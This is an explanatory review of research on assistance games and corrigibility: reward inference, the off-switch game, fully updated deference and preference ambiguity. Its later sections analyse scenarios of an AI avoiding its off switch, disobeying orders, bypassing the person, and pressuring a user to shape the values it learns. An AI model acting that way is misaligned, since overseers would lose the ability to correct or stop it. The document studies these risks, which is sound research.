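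The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, someone who deletes two paragraphs on her phone might have rewritten them if she had been at her desk. If the assistant assumes that rewriting was an option, it will take the deletion as evidence that she didn't want those paragraphs at all.

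Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mistake about the options. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the assistant's belief often didn't shift enough to change its behaviour. Losses were largest when the person and the assistant each considered options that the other didn't, and the best option was only on the assistant's list. In the extreme case, the person chose the option that was worst on the assistant's list for her true reward, so the assistant moved towards the opposite of what she wanted.

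### What silence means

The second update in the email example assumes that the person read the client's email before sending it. If she sent it unread, she would have left it unchanged under every hypothesis, so the assistant's belief should stay at 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. If the assistant thinks there is an even chance that she read it, the likelihoods become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the belief moves only to about 0.24, 0.54 and 0.22. Knowing whether she opened the draft, and for how long, would therefore help the assistant interpret the lack of edits.

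Silence can mean approval or disapproval, even from someone who is paying attention. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked people to train a virtual agent with rewards and punishments, and classified 227 training sessions by when the trainer responded. In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so silence suggested a mistake. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. In only 6, the trainer usually punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones, so silence suggested approval. In the remaining 3, the trainer rarely responded.

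Their model turns these habits into likelihoods. Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions, and says nothing about 10% of the actions she considers correct and 90% of those she considers wrong. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. For a trainer with the opposite habit, these probabilities swap. If a trainer is silent 10% of the time in both cases, her silence gives no information about whether the action was correct. Loftin and colleagues' algorithms can estimate the trainer's habit during training, so the designer doesn't need to know it beforehand.

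The email example treats silence as approval, which was the least common habit among trainers who regularly gave feedback. This reading of silence is more plausible for emails than for virtual agents, because an email the user dislikes will go out under her name unless she changes it. It is less plausible for a summary or suggestion, which she can ignore.

Explicit feedback varies between people too. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score the same attempts by a robot at Set, a game in which players look for three cards that match according to certain rules. Nine people scored failed attempts only by how many of the right cards the robot had picked, seven only by how closely its cards followed the rules, and 20 by both. When the researchers trained models on simulated scores based on each person's habits, some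 reasonable ways of scoring taught the game significantly better than others. A "6" may therefore mean different things from different users. An assistant that works with one person for months has time to learn her habits, as the door-opening assistant of Fern and colleagues did. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) adds that when someone steps in and how she does it carry complementary information.

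### Literal and pragmatic readings

In all these cases, the person acts only to get the result she wants. As Theorem 3 showed, she can sometimes do better by acting partly to teach. A literal assistant assumes she acts as though nobody were learning from her, while a pragmatic assistant assumes she chooses her actions partly to teach it.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot that watches a person walk to infer whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose the robot knows that the pavement is allowed, starts with even odds on the grass, and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that someone allowed on the grass would still take the pavement half the time, so its belief that the grass is forbidden rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A pragmatic robot assumes that a teacher would have used the grass to show that it was allowed,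 so it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) builds this kind of reasoning into CIRL. Its simulated person is noisily rational, but she values each action partly by how it will change the assistant's belief. Her choice of action and the assistant's correct interpretation of it therefore depend on each other. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, and at every step it looks for a rule for acting and a rule for interpreting that are consistent with each other.

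In one of their examples, the person wants soup but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of chopping spinach. A literal assistant doesn't correct its mistake. A pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. Her actions are the same in both cases. With four recipes, the pair's chance of cooking the right meal depended heavily on how reliably she chose her actions:

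| The person's reliability | Literal assistant, person not teaching | Pragmatic assistant, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in the person as well as the assistant, so the gap isn't the benefit of pragmatic reading alone.

The person and the assistant also need to agree on what her actions mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red button and a blue button who wants the assistant to fetch a red or a blue object. She can press red for the red object or red for the blue one, as long as she and the assistant follow the same convention. People tend to settle on the more obvious convention, and a designer has to hope that the assistant will settle on the same one.

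The most familiar examples of pragmatic reading come from language. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by not moving at all, but a person who wanted that would have said so. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues built an assistant that can handle "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024). It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and is describing part of it. It considers which plans would explain her movements and words, using a language model to estimate how likely the words are under each plan, and then fetches the red key that best serves those plans. In two simulated environments, it was more accurate and more helpful than both GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, and an assistant that took instructions literally.

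Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against treating the assistant's own actions as evidence about the person's goal, a mistake that a long-term assistant could easily make. An assistant that has stood still so far might otherwise conclude that the person wants something she can get without help. Similarly, a folder full of long emails that the assistant wrote is not in itself evidence that she likes long emails.

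A user can also say directly how widely a lesson applies. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people in a game in which one player collected coloured shapes and the other, the teacher, knew the shapes' values and sent messages by chat. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, general descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" in 34%, and advice about what the player should have done in only 6%. Teachers moved from descriptions to praise as their partners improved. Praise for one move, like an edit, leaves unclear how widely the lesson applies, whereas a user who writes "I like short emails to colleagues" limits it to emails to colleagues.

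Sumers and colleagues then paired human teachers with artificial learners. A literal learner improved from the feedback, but a pragmatic one came closer to the performance of human learners, who could also see their scores. This learner was pragmatic in a looser sense than Fisac and colleagues' assistant, because it was a literal model with some added assumptions about how people talk. The result supports reading more into people's words than their literal meaning, but the experiment didn't test the full game.

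### The inference ceiling

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a literal assistant can leave the person unable to get what she wants. In its example, a person and an assistant build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The "wide" shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. Let b be the assistant's initial belief that she wants the wide shape.

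Suppose she places her block at the side. A literal assistant assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wanted the wide shape, a perfectly rational builder would certainly place it there. If she wanted the tall shape, she could place the two remaining blocks in either order, so she would choose the side half the time. Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

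Assuming that she is more rational brings the belief closer to 2b/(1 + b) but never above it. The same limit applies to the robot on the pavement, which is why its belief rose only from 1/2 to 2/3.

If she places her block at the side, the assistant also places its block at the side only if it considers the wide shape more likely than the tall one. The ceiling on the wide shape's probability is 2b/(1 + b), which is above 1/2 only when b is above 1/3. With b = 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3, so if she wants the wide shape, both of her moves produce the wrong one. If she places her block at the side, the assistant adds one on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, the assistant becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out stranger moves, such as putting a block far from the others, reasoning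 that a robot that saw one would probably lose confidence in its model and stop.

One round of best responses, in which each player adapts to a model of the other, removes the ceiling. The reward is 1 for each correctly placed block and −1 for each wrong one.

1. Start with a person who builds as if she were alone.
2. Work out how a literal assistant would respond to her. Give it some noise, so that it usually makes the move it considers best but sometimes makes the other.
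3. Work out what a person who foresees those responses would do. With b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the assistant, her expected rewards are:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

4. Give the real assistant this person as its model. She always chooses the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one, so a block at the side now proves that she wants the wide shape, whatever the value of b.

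If she wants the tall shape, she prefers the top because it makes the literal assistant certain of her goal and so less likely to make a mistake. When b is below 1/3, this preference depends on the noise in the second step, because a literal assistant that never made mistakes would complete the tall shape after either move. She would then have no reason to prefer either move, and her choice would carry no information.

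Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game, and computing it takes no more effort than planning for a known goal. But the proof requires several conditions:

- Each goal needs its own signals. No action can be the teaching person's best choice for two different goals.
- Teaching has to be free. She must be able to signal her goal and still get the full reward that the two would earn if the assistant had known it from the start. The paperclip example fails this condition, because making one of each costs her 0.02.
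- She has to be almost perfectly rational and to foresee the literal assistant's responses. In the block example with b = 0.2, if the person's own β is 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in the wide shape to 0.71. If her β is 1, the belief reaches only 0.31, and the assistant still builds the tall shape.
- Both players have to know b, since her best move can depend on what the assistant already believes.

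Shortening an email to a colleague doesn't meet the first condition, because the edit makes sense both for someone who wants all emails short and for someone who wants only emails to colleagues short. The user would need to give a different signal, such as a sentence stating her preference.

### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan had already warned that pragmatic reading can backfire. They prove that in any game in which both players receive the same reward, the four combinations of assistant and person rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

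1. pragmatic assistant, teaching person
2. literal assistant, teaching person
3. literal assistant, person not teaching
4. pragmatic assistant, person not teaching

The proof takes three steps. The first combination is at least as good as the second because the pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a teaching person. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching by definition doesn't make the person do worse with a literal assistant. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal assistant is the best response to someone who isn't teaching. So the mistake of reading a teacher literally is never worse than the mistake of reading a non-teacher pragmatically.

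The block example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the assistant knows this, and everyone is perfectly rational. The pair then builds the right shape this often:

| | Person teaching | Person not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic assistant | 100% | 60% |
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which suits 80% of people. The pragmatic assistant fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. It does better on average than the literal assistant only if more than half of people teach. If 1% of people wanted the wide shape, about 98% would have to teach for the pragmatic assistant to do better.

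Milli and Dragan also tested the two readings on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each colour either safe or costly. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others, in the half of the conditions that involved teaching, also earned the points of a learner who would see their route. When people weren't teaching, the pragmatic assistant was worse than the literal one at inferring which colours were safe, as the theory predicts. Even when people were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly.

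One reason may be that some people who are told to teach don't behave like the teacher in the model. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mix, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal assistant's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at 90%. Real people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

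A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted people's moves much more accurately, but an assistant that used it inferred their rewards no better. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can make inference worse. To infer θ, the assistant needs to know how much more likely an action is under one θ than under another, and a model can predict most actions well while getting those ratios wrong. Milli and Dragan suggest making assistants easier to teach rather than having them assume more about their teachers. Jeon and colleagues found a similar risk when an assistant reads meaning into the kind of feedback a person chose, such as switching the assistant off instead of correcting it. This helped when simulated people chose the kind of feedback carefully but did harm when they chose at random.

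Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that control matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic assistant gives a person more control over the outcome because it responds more strongly to what she does, whether or not its model of her is right. In the block example, someone who wants the wide shape can never get it from the literal assistant when b is below 1/3. With the pragmatic assistant, a person who gets the wrong shape could have avoided it by starting with a block on top. The reply is sound for a person who knows the convention or has time to learn it, but it doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's finding about how well an assistant infers what people want from the way they actually behave.

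Working together for months weakens the case for pragmatic reading, at least for preferences that last. The ceiling limits what the assistant can learn from one action, but a literal assistant's odds on the wide shape double each time the person starts at the side. If she wants the wide shape every time, the probability it assigns to that shape rises from 0.2 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 2/3, so by the third attempt it builds what she wants. A pragmatic assistant that assumes perfect rationality builds the right shape on the first attempt if she is teaching. If she isn't, a single block at the side can make it certain of the wrong goal, and later evidence can't correct it because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

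## Does an uncertain assistant keep accepting correction?

An assistant that has become certain about a person may also have no reason to let her correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a very small CIRL game to study when an assistant would let a person switch it off. The concern is that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The researchers asked whether uncertainty about the goal changes this.

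### The off-switch game

Suppose the assistant has drafted a reply to a client. Sending it is worth u to the person, where u may be positive or negative. She knows u, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can send the reply without asking, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the reply and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields u, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.

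A person who never errs allows the reply only when u is positive, so waiting yields the larger of u and 0. Without her, the assistant has to rely on its average estimate, and the most it can expect is the larger of E[u] and 0. The value of deference is the difference between the two:

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

This is never negative, because max(u, 0) is always at least as large as both u and 0. It is positive whenever the assistant thinks u could be either positive or negative.

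Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reply is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Sending it without asking has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, so without asking, the assistant does best to switch itself off and get 0. If it asks, the person allows the reply only when it is worth 10, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 6 more than the best alternative.

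The assistant benefits from asking only because the person's decision depends on u. If it models her as pressing the switch at random, regardless of u, then asking gives it an average of what it would get from sending the reply and from switching itself off, which is never more than the larger of the two.

### How learning weakens deference

Now suppose the assistant has learned enough about the person from months of edits to be 95% sure she would want the reply sent. Sending it without asking is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and asking is worth 9.5, so the value of deference has fallen from 6 to 1.

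Real people also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the reply is good or bad, asking is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.05 × 20 × ε = 9.5 − 10.5ε

This is more than 8.5 only if ε is below 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. The same calculation for other beliefs gives:

| Probability that the reply is good | Best option without asking | Asking a person who never errs | Value of deference | Asking pays if she errs less than |
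|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 42.9% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | never |

So the assistant has less reason to defer as it learns, even when it learns correctly. The table also leaves out any loss to the person from being interrupted. If each interruption caused her a loss of 0.5, the assistant should stop asking at 0.99 even if she never made a mistake.

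Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that an assistant should sometimes bypass the person. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. For a belief about u that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c

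Here, s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as u increases, and c is the probability that she overrules the assistant's best guess. Learning reduces σ², which shrinks the only term that favours asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on just five statistics.

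A designer could try to preserve deference by making the assistant permanently less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the assistant defer more, but the person got less value from the assistant. The loss was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from, because it needs enough information to propose a good one.

### When disobeying serves the person better

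The off-switch game lasts one round. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version in which the person orders an action each round and the assistant decides whether to obey. The assistant uses her orders to learn θ, which is again the weights on the features of each action.

An assistant that acts on the mean of its belief about what a person wants provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. As the assistant learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones for her. If she tells it to reply to everyone on a thread when she clearly meant to reply to one person, it replies to that person. Someone who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from this kind of assistant, although the assistant takes longer to learn what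 she wants.

These results assume that the assistant knows which features matter. In simulations with ten possible actions, assistants with missing features obeyed too rarely, and their users could have done better with an assistant that always obeyed. For example, an assistant that considers only length and formality may overrule an order that makes sense given the client's feelings. Assistants with irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than necessary but still learned to give the person the full benefit. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

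They also propose a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders regardless, but after each one it works out which θ would best explain that order alone and whether it would have obeyed under that θ. With the right features, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this raised the reward when features were missing and didn't lower it in the long run when none were missing.

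### Mistakes in the program

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an off switch has to work when other parts of the system have failed, including the part that calculates rewards. In Carey's example, an assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the assistant calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

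The faulty assistant estimates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ. It is as uncertain about θ as it should be under the theory, but this makes no difference because the risky action looks better than the safe one for both values. Revealing θ to the assistant doesn't help, and neither does telling it to shut down. The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

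Carey then considers an assistant with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told. The person can order the safe action and shut down any assistant that disobeys, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But the faulty assistant can defeat this rule if it can avoid situations where the shutdown switch works. Carey also tries compensating the assistant for the reward it would lose by shutting down. This fails when avoiding the switch brings even a slight benefit, such as freeing some computing resources.

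The test for missing features doesn't catch every mistake either. Carey describes an assistant that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then keeps choosing the bad action. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove or avoid.

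Hadfield-Menell defended the theory in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, but accepted that missing features can make an assistant confidently wrong. In Hadfield-Menell's view, an assistant should judge for itself when to defer only if its designers have probably identified the relevant features, as they may have for a self-driving car. Otherwise it should defer for a long initial period. To plan for the worst case, designers should also consider as broad a set of reward functions as possible. With a broader set, the assistant needs more information from the person before it becomes useful, and the set doesn't protect against Carey's sign error unless it includes the possibility that the reward formula is wrong. Carey doubts that designers can cover everything that might matter, because exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

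### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the assistant has to decide now whether to ask. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a capable AI would have a better option: avoid being switched off, learn what people want, and then act alone. *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The assistant defers because the person knows something about its goal that it doesn't.
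2. Her behaviour must then carry information about the goal, so the assistant can learn the goal by observing her.
3. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of its remaining hypotheses, as in the deployment phase of the paperclip game. From then on it behaves like an assistant with a fixed goal.
4. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it expects to do better later.

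In the email example, with a 0.6 chance that the reply is good and a person who errs 10% of the time, asking is worth 6 − 14 × 0.1 = 4.6. The new option is attractive because the assistant would get 6 if it could work out u from her old emails and then decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the person's decision the only source of information in their game, but they acknowledge that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

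This does the person no harm if the assistant ends up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with the wrong goal. It is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is. It therefore has a reason to ask people what colour they like, but no reason to let them switch it off.

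The same article includes replies from Stuart Russell, a co-author of the CIRL and off-switch papers. He argues that the paperclip AI has a badly chosen prior, which gives zero probability to everything people really want. An AI that starts with a weak prior and gradually narrows it would act cautiously and ask permission while it learned. It should never become absolutely certain of something false. He also applies the off-switch argument to the plan of waiting and observing. Unless that plan is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should propose it to people and let them refuse.

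Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops deferring once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict when this will happen. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from what they really value. A perfect rule would produce an AI that needs no correction, which is different from one that accepts correction when the rule is wrong.

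Hadfield-Menell largely agrees about the endpoint. He said on AXRP that if designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty is truly gone, "you do actually not need an off switch". The assistant might never reach that point if the user's preferences keep changing, because there would always be more to learn. Hadfield-Menell also thinks it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit.

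The dispute is therefore about whether an assistant can end up with a wrong belief that the person can't correct. A wide prior keeps the true θ possible, but the evidence moves the assistant towards it only if its model of her behaviour is roughly right. The previous section described real people who didn't behave like the model, and some differences in θ may not affect behaviour at all. Russell adds that a prior that excludes the true reward function may still include one that would give people 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. That is true, but it doesn't show that the prior will include one so close. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, an assistant whose model left out features could leave the person worse off than one that simply obeyed.

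### Influencing the answer

Armstrong (2016) raises a different problem in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. If an assistant's goal is whatever it learns that the person wants, it may try to influence what it learns. For example, if short emails are easier to write, the assistant could pressure the person into saying that she likes them.

Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replied in the comments that this can't happen in CIRL, where θ is fixed before the assistant acts and nothing the assistant does can change it. The assistant also can't expect to push its own belief in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible future beliefs always equals its current belief.

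Taylor's example is an AI that thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Taking heroin is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. Whether or not the AI gives her any, she will then say whether she likes it, and the AI expects her to be right 80% of the time. It calculates:

| Her answer | Probability | AI's belief that she likes heroin |
|---|---|---|
| She likes it | 44% | 73% |
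| She doesn't | 56% | 14% |

The weighted average of the two beliefs is still 40%. Giving her heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1 and produces no extra information, so the AI doesn't do it.

This AI makes a bad prediction, because someone who has just been given heroin may well ask for more. Armstrong replied that an AI that predicted this correctly could still treat the person as rational, by concluding that she likes heroin when someone forces it on her. Christiano and Taylor responded that Armstrong was using one model to predict people and another to infer their values, which is not how CIRL works.

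They are right about CIRL as originally defined. Armstrong's argument applies when the goal is the person's answer instead of the preference behind it, because the assistant can change the answer. Christiano accepted that an AI could be manipulative if its designers made the values it pursues depend on its own actions, but he didn't expect them to do so. Armstrong thought that most proposals for learning values had this flaw, probably including those based on approval. An assistant trained to get a thumbs up has it too, since it can earn one by changing the user's mind as well as by doing what she wanted.

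### When the assistant knows more

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption and found that the best assistant sometimes does not defer even to a perfectly rational person.

In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

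| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which kind of code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, because the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and agree on version 2.0. The average reward is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, but the average reward rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant doesn't ask her about legacy code because, at worst, that code fails harmlessly.

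If the person knows everything the assistant knows, always asking is an optimal policy. However, Garber and colleagues found that giving her more information can make the assistant ask less. In a version with three operating systems, the assistant always asked when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the full number, it asked about only one of the two kinds of code. The average reward rose from 1 to 4/3, but she had less control.

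If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to her, which solves the problem. When communication is limited, allowing even one more message can make the assistant ask her less often. An email assistant that has read a long thread should therefore tell the user what it found when it asks whether to send the reply.

Bypassing the human increases the reward in these games, but Garber and colleagues note that it could still harm her, because the reward function may not capture everything she cares about. Their results assume a single round and no penalty for feedback, and they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

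### Deference as an objective

In all the arguments so far, the assistant defers only when its belief gives it a reason to. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference an objective in itself. Nayebi's aim is a corrigible system, meaning one that accepts shutdown and correction without trying to prevent or cause them, and otherwise does its job. The assistant has five objectives, in order of priority:

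1. Propose actions and wait for the person. Waiting scores 1, while acting without permission or switching itself off scores −1.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five scores. The weight on waiting is so large that acting without permission always lowers the sum by more than the assistant could gain on the task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game with private information, the optimal assistant always waits when it can, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. Within those limits, it does the task as well as possible. The proof doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about the person's preferences or on how often she errs. In the email example, the assistant asks at 0.99 just as it does at 0.60, so learning no longer makes it less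 deferential.

The result that the assistant waits follows almost directly from rewarding it for waiting. Making sure that a trained assistant has these objectives is harder. Nayebi proves that if the learned objectives and the assistant's planning are both slightly inaccurate, the probability of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the size of the errors. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves. The one-round bound requires the learned score to be close to the true one in every possible situation, and a sign error like Carey's in the deference objective would break that condition. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether a hacked assistant will ever violate the safety objectives, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

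Corrigibility doesn't guarantee that the assistant is useful. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can do harm on average, and that a beneficial one may not be corrigible. To show that the five objectives do no harm on average, Nayebi has to assume that the person stops the assistant whenever her information favours stopping it, and that switching it off does no harm on average. Someone who uses such an assistant for months would have to approve every email. At 0.99, being asked gains her at most 0.2 per email, and she would do better on average without being asked if she decides wrongly more than 2% of the time. In return, she can still stop the assistant when its belief about her is wrong.

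## Preferences that are ambiguous, unknown to the person or changing

Even an assistant that always defers needs an estimate of θ to propose anything useful. CIRL assumes that the person's behaviour can reveal θ, that she knows θ, that θ stays the same, and that the assistant cannot change it. All four assumptions can fail when someone works with an assistant for months.

### Preferences or mistakes

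Ng and Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour even when the person acts perfectly. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Some of it disappears if the assistant can watch the person in enough different situations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a further kind that remains however long the assistant watches. It arises because people make systematic mistakes, and the assistant doesn't know which of their actions are mistakes.

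Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns what a person wants into what she does, including her biases. The assistant sees only the result. Suppose a person always shortens emails to colleagues and always leaves long emails to clients as they are. Each of these explanations predicts exactly those edits:

| What she wants | How she acts on it |
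|---|---|
| Short emails to colleagues, long ones to clients | She picks the email she prefers |
| Short emails to everyone | She is too nervous to cut anything addressed to a client |
| Nothing in particular | She edits out of habit |
| Long emails to colleagues, short ones to clients | She always picks the email she likes less |

Since the likelihoods are equal, a thousand more emails of the same kind would leave the prior odds between the four rows unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. An assistant that picks one of the compatible reward functions and maximises it therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

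The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can reproduce the behaviour with a few more instructions, by running one on the other. So no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
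2. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that description. One is that she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is that she gets a point for doing exactly what she does, and maximises points.
3. A sensible explanation also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. The behaviour doesn't contain that information, so the program is longer.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't even settle whether they have one set of preferences or the exact opposite. If the designer reverses the sign of every reward and makes the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, the predicted behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. The noisily rational model has the same symmetry, because multiplying both β and all the values by −1 leaves every probability unchanged.

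The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would work like that.

They leave open that an assistant can learn preferences, but argue that it needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. People often agree when they judge someone to be irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Even weak ones help a lot. For example, requiring β to be positive removes the last row of the table. The first two rows are harder to separate, because both describe ordinary people. It would help to assume that what she says when she isn't under pressure is better evidence than what she does when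 she is nervous, and then to ask her.

Researchers often use such assumptions. In Milli and Dragan's grid experiment, people earned points for their moves, and the analysis assumed they wanted the points. No such incentive determines a user's taste in emails. A language model may have learned many shared assumptions about people from their writing, but it would still have to work out whether this user is nervous or likes long emails to clients.

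### A person who is still finding out

CIRL also assumes that the person knows θ from the start. Someone in a new job may not know whether clients respond better to bullet points or to paragraphs, and so may not know which she wants. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

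1. The person suggests an arm, based on the results she has seen so far.
2. The assistant pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and what reward it gave. The assistant never sees the reward.

Suppose the assistant always pulls the arm the person has suggested most often. If she already knows the best arm and only occasionally suggests another by mistake, the assistant will make a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that if she is still learning, an assistant following the same rule can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

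Suppose a user knows that paragraphs work half the time. Bullet points work 70% of the time, but she doesn't know that, so she tries them and keeps using them until their success rate falls below one half. On her own, she would abandon the better format with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, because of bad luck early on. Once she has asked for paragraphs often enough for the assistant to start writing them, neither will return to bullet points, because she gets no new evidence about them. She keeps asking for paragraphs, and the assistant takes each request as further evidence that she prefers them.

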